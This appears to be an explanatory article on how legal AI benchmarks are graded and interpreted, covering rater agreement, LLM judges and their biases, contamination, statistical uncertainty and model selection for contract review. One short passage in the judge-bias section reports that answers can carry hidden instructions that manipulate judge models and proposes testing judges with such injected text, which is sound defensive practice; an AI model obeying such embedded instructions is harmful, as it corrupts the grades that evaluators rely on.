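A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The value is low here because at least one lawyer said "no" to 15 clauses, and both said "no" to only 5 of those. If each lawyer had said "yes" to 50 clauses and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

*LAMUS* (2026), a collection of labelled US court decisions, reproduces a common scale that calls kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The same 90% agreement can count as moderate or substantial, depending on how common each label is. Authors don't always follow the scale. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal judgments, describes a kappa of 0.452 between its LLM judge and legal experts as substantial.

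Comparing graders who award points requires other measures. A correlation shows whether two graders rank answers similarly, but it can hide a difference in strictness. Nagl points out that a grader who gives every answer three points too many can still correlate perfectly with the correct grades. The extra points don't affect the ranking, but they can decide whether someone passes. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German exam cases that Nagl helped to build, therefore also reports the average size of the differences and the agreement on pass or fail.

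Single graders are often unreliable. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. This is what the standard formula for averaging n graders, each with reliability r, predicts:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) ≈ 0.96

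Three professors would reach 0.81, so a benchmark can gain a lot from using three graders instead of one. However, averaging their grades doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

Disagreement can also come from a few difficult items. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Their agreement was only 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that works for more than two graders. Three of the answers raised a point that the grading regulation didn't cover. Without those answers, agreement was 0.73, so the obvious remedy is to clarify the regulation.

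### JudgmentBench: scoring or comparing

Lawyers may find it easier to say which of two memos is better than to score each one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection by Harvey. In one task, the model has to tell a client what the client may do between signing and closing a deal. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task that awards points for substance, structure and style and deducts points for faults such as hallucinations.

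Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. Yang and colleagues treated these three levels as the correct ranking. They could not use lawyers' scores or preferences as the standard, because those were the methods they wanted to compare. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences between the levels realistic.

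The graders were 51 practising attorneys with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, an attorney received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or picked the better answer in each of the three pairs. The attorneys switched methods after every task. In total, they gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences.

| Result | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
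| Single judgments that favoured the higher level (chance is 50%) | 54% | 67% |
| Tasks where the pooled judgments put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 57% | 97% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

A single comparison was wrong a third of the time, but pooling the comparisons removed most of the errors. Each pair of levels received an average of 17 comparisons per task. If each is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubric much less because its scores barely distinguished the levels. When two answers were compared on a single criterion, they earned the same number of points about three quarters of the time. All the answers came from the same model and used the same documents, so they may have made mostly the same legal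 points.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite lower-level answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the attorneys judged 300 of these new pairs and preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% of the original pairs.

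If the rewriting only reversed the effect of length, then length first helped the excellent answers and later hurt them by the same amount, so each effect is half the drop, or 13.3 points. The excellent answers were originally 20.3 points above chance, so about two thirds of their advantage was associated with length. This estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the share not associated with length is 6% to 57%. A longer memo can also be a better one, and the rewriting may have improved the lower-level answers. Still, the attorneys' comparisons may have measured length better than legal quality.

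The most experienced attorneys, those with at least 20 years in practice, favoured the higher level in only 56% of comparisons and 51% of rubric judgments, which also gives some reason for doubt. The levels may have differed in ways that matter less to senior lawyers.

JudgmentBench supports using comparisons to rank models on whole pieces of work, provided the answers are of similar length. A comparison doesn't show whether the preferred memo is good enough to send to a client, or what the other one lacks. A rubric is better suited to those questions, once someone has checked on sample answers that its criteria separate good work from bad.

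Comparisons also stop saving time as the number of models grows. Three answers require three scores or three comparisons, but ten answers require ten scores or 45 comparisons. At the median times above, scoring ten answers takes 47 minutes and comparing every pair takes 86. Comparing every pair takes longer than scoring when there are six or more answers, although researchers can compare a sample of the pairs and estimate the ranking from those.

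### What the human baselines allowed

A claim that AI outperforms lawyers depends on what the lawyers were allowed to do. Human participants worked under very different conditions in Vals AI's VLAIR and the Stanford-led study by Salinas and colleagues.

| | Salinas and colleagues | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16 contract-law professors | Lawyers from one US law firm |
| Questions | 40 typical student questions | 200 legal research questions |
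| Time | About 3 minutes of writing per answer | Two weeks for the whole set |
| Sources | No additional research | Anything except generative AI |
| AI systems | Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM with the casebook | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT |
| Grading | Professors chose the better of two answers | Lawyers and law librarians gave points |

In the professors' study, each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues, as they might in office hours. The models received a target length based on the professors' sample answers, usually 50 to 108 words. The professors then read pairs of anonymous answers, never including their own, and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give a student.

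The 16 professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's 75% of the time, and each of them did so in most cases. The best professor did about as well as the models. The professors flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI answers. The 75% figure covers fewer than the study's 2,918 comparisons, because some of those were between two AI answers.

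Longer answers tended to win here too, but length and other features of style explained only part of the models' lead. The models also did about equally well on questions with clear answers and those without. These results are good evidence that a model from 2025 could write a better short explanation than most professors could in three minutes without looking anything up. They don't show how the models would compare with professors who had time for research. The participants were also volunteers, 16 of the 60 professors invited.

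The comparison was fairer to the lawyers in Vals AI's study because they could use ordinary research tools. They still averaged 69%, below the AI products' 74% to 78%. At least two graders scored each response without knowing who had written it. Half the score was for accuracy, 40% for the authority of the sources and 10% for presentation.

The lawyers probably lost points because their answers were short. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, they cited the statute and one case but did not explain the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products gave more detail and scored 80% to 100%. A busy partner might have been satisfied with the short answer and asked a follow-up question, but the study didn't allow follow-up questions.

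Some of the margins Vals AI reports are inconsistent with the total scores. It says the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers' wins averaged 9 points. This would put the products at least 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the total scores differ by only 5 to 9 points. The margins may come from a different calculation, so the total scores are safer to use.

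Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the leading legal research companies were absent from the study. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so the products tested may not be typical. Neither study tested lawyers using AI themselves, as many now would.

### Validating an LLM judge

Expert grading is too expensive for large benchmarks. JudgmentBench took 242 hours of attorneys' time. Most benchmarks with written answers therefore use an LLM judge and compare its grades with lawyers' grades on a sample.

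For Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three candidate judges grade 341 rubric criteria, covering 45 answers to 15 questions. The attorneys' majority vote was the reference grade for each criterion.

| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.72 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.73 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
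| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.71 | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| One attorney compared with another | 83.4% | 0.64 | | |

They chose GPT-5.4 because its two kinds of error were nearly balanced. A judge that mostly fails good work would push down all-pass scores.

The table favors the models over the attorneys because it compares the models with a majority vote, which is more reliable than the single colleague with whom it compares each attorney. If the attorneys are equally accurate and err independently, agreement of 83.4% between two of them implies that each is right about 91% of the time. A model with the same accuracy would match the majority on about 89% of the criteria. The three model judges scored slightly below that, so they were probably about as good as a single attorney, or a little worse.

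A validation should also check the score that the benchmark reports. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on whether a whole answer passed for 39 of the 45 answers (86.7%). With so few answers, the true agreement rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Other recent studies report a wide range of agreement. They use different measures, so the table can't rank the judges.

| Study | Judge with human experts | Experts with each other |
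|---|---|---|
| *LexRubric*, Chinese legal advice and exams | Kappa 0.59 | Not reported |
| *BenGER*, German exam cases | Correlation 0.76, kappa 0.60 on pass or fail | 0.63 (reliability of one grader) |
| *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Thai bar essays | Correlation 0.52 to 0.76 | Alpha 0.36 |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 on law firm tasks | Rank correlation 0.20 with rubrics, 0.38 with comparisons | 0.44 with rubrics |

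Nagl, who collected many such results, finds that a rubric written for the specific task raises agreement between model judges and human graders the most. He also recommends testing a judge on tasks that weren't used to tune its instructions, and repeating the validation whenever the model changes. In one study he cites, model updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

### Known biases of LLM judges

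A model grader can agree with lawyers on average and still favour certain kinds of answer, and the best-known bias is towards long ones. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the higher-level answer 89% of the time, compared with 67% for the attorneys. The model may have been better at recognising quality or more biased towards long answers. Researchers can test for length bias by padding an answer with irrelevant text and checking whether its score rises. In pairwise grading, the order of the answers can also affect the result, so researchers should present each pair in both orders.

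Polished writing can hide serious mistakes from a grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test based on the exam for Poland's public procurement appeals board. GPT-4o had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had failed all three, with 8 to 37 points. GPT-4o gave far more credit than the committee for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument. GPT-4o is an old model and there were only three judgments, but the gap is large.

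Model graders can also be too lenient about legal concepts. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared lawyers with Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that the model accepted concepts similar to the right one but legally different. A model might accept "termination" where the rubric says "rescission", although termination ends a contract for the future while rescission undoes it.

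A model used as a grader may also give higher scores to answers from its own model family. Salinas and colleagues reduced this risk by using Meta's Llama-4 Maverick to rank systems built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Maverick matched the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor did. On Legal Research Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded other OpenAI models. A Claude model came first and GPT-5.4-mini came last, so a large bias is unlikely, but a bias of a few points remains possible.

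Some answers contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the judge model. Nagl cites a study in which such attacks succeeded against rubric-based judges 56.9% of the time. Benchmark builders can test for this by adding such an instruction to a weak answer before they rely on the judge.

Ordinary validation is least likely to reveal a bias against minority views, because the reference is usually a majority vote or an average. On the contested answers in the Thai study, 22 of 26 LLM judges scored in or near the range of the examiners' majority, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. Nagl found no study that tested whether an automatic grader gives proper credit to a legal answer whose reasoning is defensible but differs from the reference.

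## What a benchmark score does and does not show

A carefully graded score accurately records how a model did on certain questions under certain conditions, but someone choosing a model wants to know how it will do on other work. Before using a score to predict that, a reader should check the answer key, the number of questions, whether the model could have already seen them, how the test was set up, and how closely it resembles the work.

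### How much room is left

On 1 October 2026, the top 27 models in Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) scored between 84.84% and 88.56%. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scored 84.32%, so a year and a half of new models improved on it by only about four points.

The remaining 11% could be questions that are too hard for current models, or questions with a wrong answer in the key. If the key were wrong for 6% of the questions, a model that knew the law perfectly would score 94%, and the leader could improve by only about 5 points instead of 11.

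Some LegalBench items are faulty, such as the diversity jurisdiction samples that omit where one defendant is from, but a few examples don't show how common such faults are. Benchmarks can also inherit mistakes from the older datasets they are built from. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from older general benchmarks that remained unchanged in newer ones, sometimes in many variants of the same item. LegalBench runs the same risk because more than half of its tasks come from three older contract datasets.

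*PoliLegalLM* (2026), which presents a legal model, reports an audit of the LawBench task in which a model recites an article of Chinese law from its number. Some gold answers had never matched their questions. Others were out of date, so a model could lose points for reciting the law now in force. The model's developers deleted the mismatched items and added "as of September 2023" to the remaining prompts. These repairs are sensible, but developers who edit a test before reporting their own model's score may be tempted to delete the items it fails. Comparisons with other models are fair only if every model takes the edited version.

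To find out what the last 11% of LegalBench consists of, researchers could start with the items that several leading models miss. If three models each got 12% of the items wrong and their errors were independent, all three would miss only 0.17% of the same items (0.12³). If all three missed the same 7%, those items would have to be unusually hard or wrongly labelled. Lawyers who had seen neither the answer key nor the models' answers could then answer those items. They should also check a random sample of the items that models get right, because a model's answer can match a wrong answer key.

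Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, can help pick which items to review. It estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. An item that strong models miss more often than weak ones is worth reviewing.

Errors in the answer key can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier work in which benchmarks with many errors made a worse model look better. This could easily happen on LegalBench, where 27 models are within four points of each other. Its total score is useful for ruling out a weak model but is a poor way to choose among the leaders.

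### The luck of the questions

Legal Research Bench, which asks models to research open-ended questions of US law, leaves much more room for improvement, but its top models' scores are just as close. On the leaderboard of Drozdov and colleagues, the first model passed 116 of the 208 private questions (55.8%), one more than each of the next three.

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get with an unlimited supply of similar questions. For the leader it is

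√(0.558 × 0.442 / 208) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 63%, which takes in the scores of the top ten models.

Standard errors for separate scores make a comparison look less certain than it is, because all the models answered the same questions. It is better to compare two models question by question. Drozdov and colleagues did this for 13 models on all 413 questions. Their counts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (38.5%) and GLM-5.2 (31.2%) imply this table:

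| | GLM-5.2 passes | GLM-5.2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes | 102 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 fails | 27 | 227 |

The two models had the same result on 329 questions, which don't help show which is better. On the other 84, Claude did better on 57 and the other model on 27. If the models were equally good, each of these 84 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would happen about once in a thousand tries. Treating the two scores as independent would put the chance at about 3 in 100. Comparing the models question by question helps because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, and the comparison removes this shared difficulty.

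Only two of the twelve pairs of neighbouring models in Drozdov and colleagues' ranking differed clearly, and they conclude that their leaderboard can sort models into tiers but not into a strict order. If two models disagree on about a fifth of the 208 test questions, as two of the models here did, one needs to lead by roughly 13 questions, or 6 percentage points, before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

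None of these figures include the variation between runs, because each model in the paper answered each question once. The top score on a long leaderboard is also likely to be a little too high, because the model that comes first out of 91 has probably had some luck with the questions.

A large number of items can also be misleading if some are duplicates. When *MExAS* reused the 13,101 clauses in CUAD, it merged 2,057 that had identical text. A model that correctly labels a standard governing-law clause gets credit each time the clause appears, although the repeats add almost no evidence about the model's ability.

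### Items the model may have seen

Contamination is possible for most of the well-known legal datasets, meaning that a model's training data may include test items or their answers. SARA has been public since 2020; CUAD, ContractNLI and LexGLUE since 2021; and LegalBench since August 2023. Many of LegalBench's items were available even earlier because they came from existing datasets. The top 27 models on LegalBench date from 2025 and 2026, after all these datasets were released.

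The meaning of a benchmark score depends partly on whether the model's training data included only the test documents or their labels too. CUAD's contracts come from public company filings, as Liu and colleagues note in their paper on ContractEval, so the training data may include a contract without the lawyers' labels. A model trained on the contract alone would still have to find the right clause, while one trained on the labels could repeat them.

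Private tests provide some evidence about the extent of contamination. Vals AI (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on several public benchmarks but trailed it by about 10% on private ones about case law and tax. We would expect this pattern if both models had seen the public items. The private tests might also be harder or test skills that the smaller model lacks, so the gap is a reason to suspect contamination but does not measure it.

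Legal Research Bench is better protected against memorisation because its questions use invented facts and only 5 of the 413 are published. The models' very low scores without search tools suggest that they had not memorised complete answers. But developers can license 200 of the unpublished questions, which resemble the test questions in subject and difficulty. Training on them would expose a model to the same lawyers' style, so its test score might overstate how well it researches other questions.

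Researchers can also contaminate a test by adjusting a system after looking at the test data. Tekin, for example, discloses that the records of the CUAD case study show access to the test data before the final run.

A benchmark item can also contain its own answer. Many benchmarks take their labels from the information that courts publish with their decisions, such as the type of case. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which sets the same five tasks for decisions from five countries, points out that the label is sometimes printed in the decision the model reads. High accuracy then measures the ability to find a word. The paper recommends two simple checks: reporting the score for always choosing the most common label, and running a keyword search without a model. A third check is to remove the label names from the text and test the same models again. This check should include several models, because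 they differ widely in how much they rely on the names.

### The same model in another set-up

Each benchmark score applies to a model used with particular instructions, tools and limits. On Legal Research Bench, removing the tools lowered the share of passed questions by an average of 22.5 percentage points. The weakest model with tools, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 12.6%, which was higher than the strongest model scored without them. For this kind of work, a firm would do better with a cheap model and a good search tool than with the best model and no access to case law.

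Time limits that had little effect on earlier models can constrain newer ones. The three-hour limit on Legal Research Bench had little effect in the original tests, but by November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1 hour 52 minutes per question and one version of Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 2 hours 7 minutes. Some of their runs probably reached the limit, which may have lowered their scores.

A model can lose points because of faults in the software that runs it. Vals AI fixed several when it updated its run of Harvey's benchmark, in which agents turn a folder of documents into finished legal work. The program now shortens the record of a long session when it becomes too large for the model to read, instead of letting the run fail. It reminds a model that stops without declaring itself finished. It also recognises more ways of writing a folder's path. Under the old version, an agent could have written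 a perfect memo and failed because the file didn't reach the graders.

The same update changed how Vals AI calculates the criteria pass rate. Previously, a criterion counted as passed only if both judges passed it. Vals AI now averages the two judges' pass rates. Suppose each judge passes 95 of 100 criteria, but they fail different ones. The old method gives 90% and the new one 95% for the same document. Vals AI warns readers not to compare the new results with the old ones.

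A benchmark score can also depend on the provider's safety filters. Claude Sonnet 5 has no published answer to the benchmark's sample question about leased trailers because the provider's content filter blocked the output. A lawyer using that service might run into the same filter, so the failure matters in practice, but it isn't evidence of what the model knows about leases.

### Which law, which language, which clients

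Guha and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench leans towards US law, and Legal Research Bench covers only US law in English. A high score on either is weak evidence that a model knows German tenancy law or can read a contract in Korean.

The area of law can matter as much as the country. On Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of GLM Legal overall, but the order reverses in family law:

| Model | All questions (208) | Health (30) | Family (22) | Cost per question |
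|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 80% | 14% | $21.61 |
| GLM Legal | 42% | 60% | 41% | $0.05 |

A family law practice that chose a model by overall score would pay about 400 times as much for one that may be worse at family law. Which model is better at family law is uncertain because their scores correspond to 3 and 9 questions out of 22. The reversal is a reason to test both models on more family law questions. Immigration has only 11 questions, so each one changes the score by about 9 percentage points.

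Within one country's law, results also differ by type of case. *ChJGBench* (2026) tests whether models can write complete Chinese court judgments, and draws on 3,462 real ones chosen to include both common and rare types of case. Models scored higher on criminal cases than on civil and administrative ones, where the claims and remedies vary more. Models specialised in law did not consistently beat large general ones, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a "legal" model is the safer choice.

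### Single skills and whole jobs

LegalBench tests one step at a time, while agent benchmarks require a finished piece of work. An agent that never finds the controlling statute can't interpret it correctly, even if it reads statutes well when given them.

Models rank differently on tests of separate skills and tests of the whole job, which suggests that the skills are a poor predictor of success at the job. Of LegalBench's top 27 models, 21 also appear on the Legal Research Bench leaderboard. The correlation between their two rankings is only about 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 21 models, a correlation this low could be due to chance. It would probably be higher if weak models were included, since they tend to do badly on everything, but buyers usually choose among strong ones.

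Five models with a LegalBench score above 84% have results on Harvey's benchmark as well:

| Model | LegalBench | Legal Research Bench | Harvey's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.3% | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.0% | 38.9% | 12.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.2% | 46.2% | 12.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.8% | 49.0% | 14.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.4% | 47.1% | 18.3% |

Gemini 4 Argon leads on all three benchmarks. The other four models rank in the reverse of their LegalBench order on Harvey's benchmark. With 120 tasks, much of that reversal could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a higher LegalBench score among them goes with a better result on Harvey's benchmark.

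Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks fourth on LegalBench with 87.4%, but 67th of 91 on Legal Research Bench with 20.7%. In the paper's tests, it came fourth of 13 models without tools and tenth with them. It made fewer tool calls than any other model and cited an average of 4 sources, compared with 6.2 in the lawyers' answers. It seems to have good legal knowledge but to stop searching too early. LegalBench can't measure that weakness because its items involve no searching.

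A point stands for something different on LegalBench than on Legal Research Bench. Gemini 4 Argon scores 33 points lower on Legal Research Bench, but that gap does not measure how much worse it does at real research than at exercises. Most LegalBench tasks are yes/no questions, on which random guessing would score about 50%. Legal Research Bench requires an answer to meet about nine criteria on average and to have valid citations, which random guessing could not achieve.

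The scoring rule alone can produce a gap of this size. Claude Opus 4.8's answers on Legal Research Bench earned 85.4% of the available credit, but only 42.9% of them passed, a difference of 42.5 points for the same answers. Pass rates were also lower on questions with more criteria. Averaged over 13 models, 41.8% of answers passed on questions with six criteria or fewer, and 15.2% on questions with thirteen or more.

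For the same reason, an answer can fail without giving wrong advice. Across the 13 models, about 41% of failed answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. The others lacked something smaller, such as a required statute, or had a bad citation. Subtracting one score from another makes sense when only one thing changes, as when the same models answer the same questions with and without tools.

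Even a score on complete legal tasks does not account for the time needed to read the answers. On Legal Research Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer, while the lawyers' reference answers averaged 536. The rubric does not deduct points for the extra length.

### Choosing tests for supply contracts

Suppose a law firm wants a model to review supply contracts for manufacturers that buy parts. For each draft, the model must report terms such as whether the supplier can raise prices, whether the buyer must buy only from this supplier, and how far the supplier's liability is limited. The worst error would be to miss an exclusivity clause on page 40 and tell the client there is none. A false alarm would take a lawyer a few minutes to check.

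The firm can use LegalBench to rule out models that score far below the leading group, then ignore LegalBench when choosing among the rest. Legal Research Bench is mostly irrelevant, because the job is to read a contract, not to search for case law. Tests based on CUAD are closer to the job, since the model has to find clauses in a whole contract or report that there are none. The firm should look for separate figures on missed clauses and on text returned for absent ones, because a combined score can hide the error it cares about most. It should also check how many test contracts contain the clauses it needs, since a score based on a handful of contracts means little. Tekin reports this number for each type of clause.

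Two other benchmarks cover related tasks. ContractScrub tests whether a model notices drafting errors, such as a wrong cross-reference. If the firm also wants the model to suggest better wording from its archive, it could look at *ACORD* (2025), which tests contract clause search. Two experienced attorneys and a trained student rated how well each clause fits a query, such as a request for an exception for intellectual property claims in a waiver of indirect damages. Many of ACORD's lowest-rated clauses came from CUAD, so a system might get some of them right by recognising a difference in style.

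These results should leave two or three candidates, which the firm can then test on 60 supply contracts from its own files. These contracts are unlikely to be in any training data. Some should lack the clauses in question, and some should have an exception many pages after the main rule. Two lawyers separately list the essential points in each contract and settle their differences before they see any model's output. Each model gets the prompt, software and file formats the firm would use every day.

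Suppose model A reports every essential point in 36 contracts and model B in 27:

| | B finds every point | B misses something |
|---|---|---|
| A finds every point | 23 | 13 |
| A misses something | 4 | 20 |

The models differ on 17 contracts, and A does better on 13 of them. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time, so the firm has a fairly good reason to prefer A. But A missed something essential in 24 of the 60 contracts, so a lawyer still needs to read every draft.

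The firm therefore needs one more trial, in which lawyers review new contracts with and without A while someone records how long they take and what they miss. Drozdov and colleagues warn that fluent, well-organised answers can look authoritative even when they are wrong. If the lawyers finish sooner with A but miss more clauses, the firm shouldn't use it for this work.
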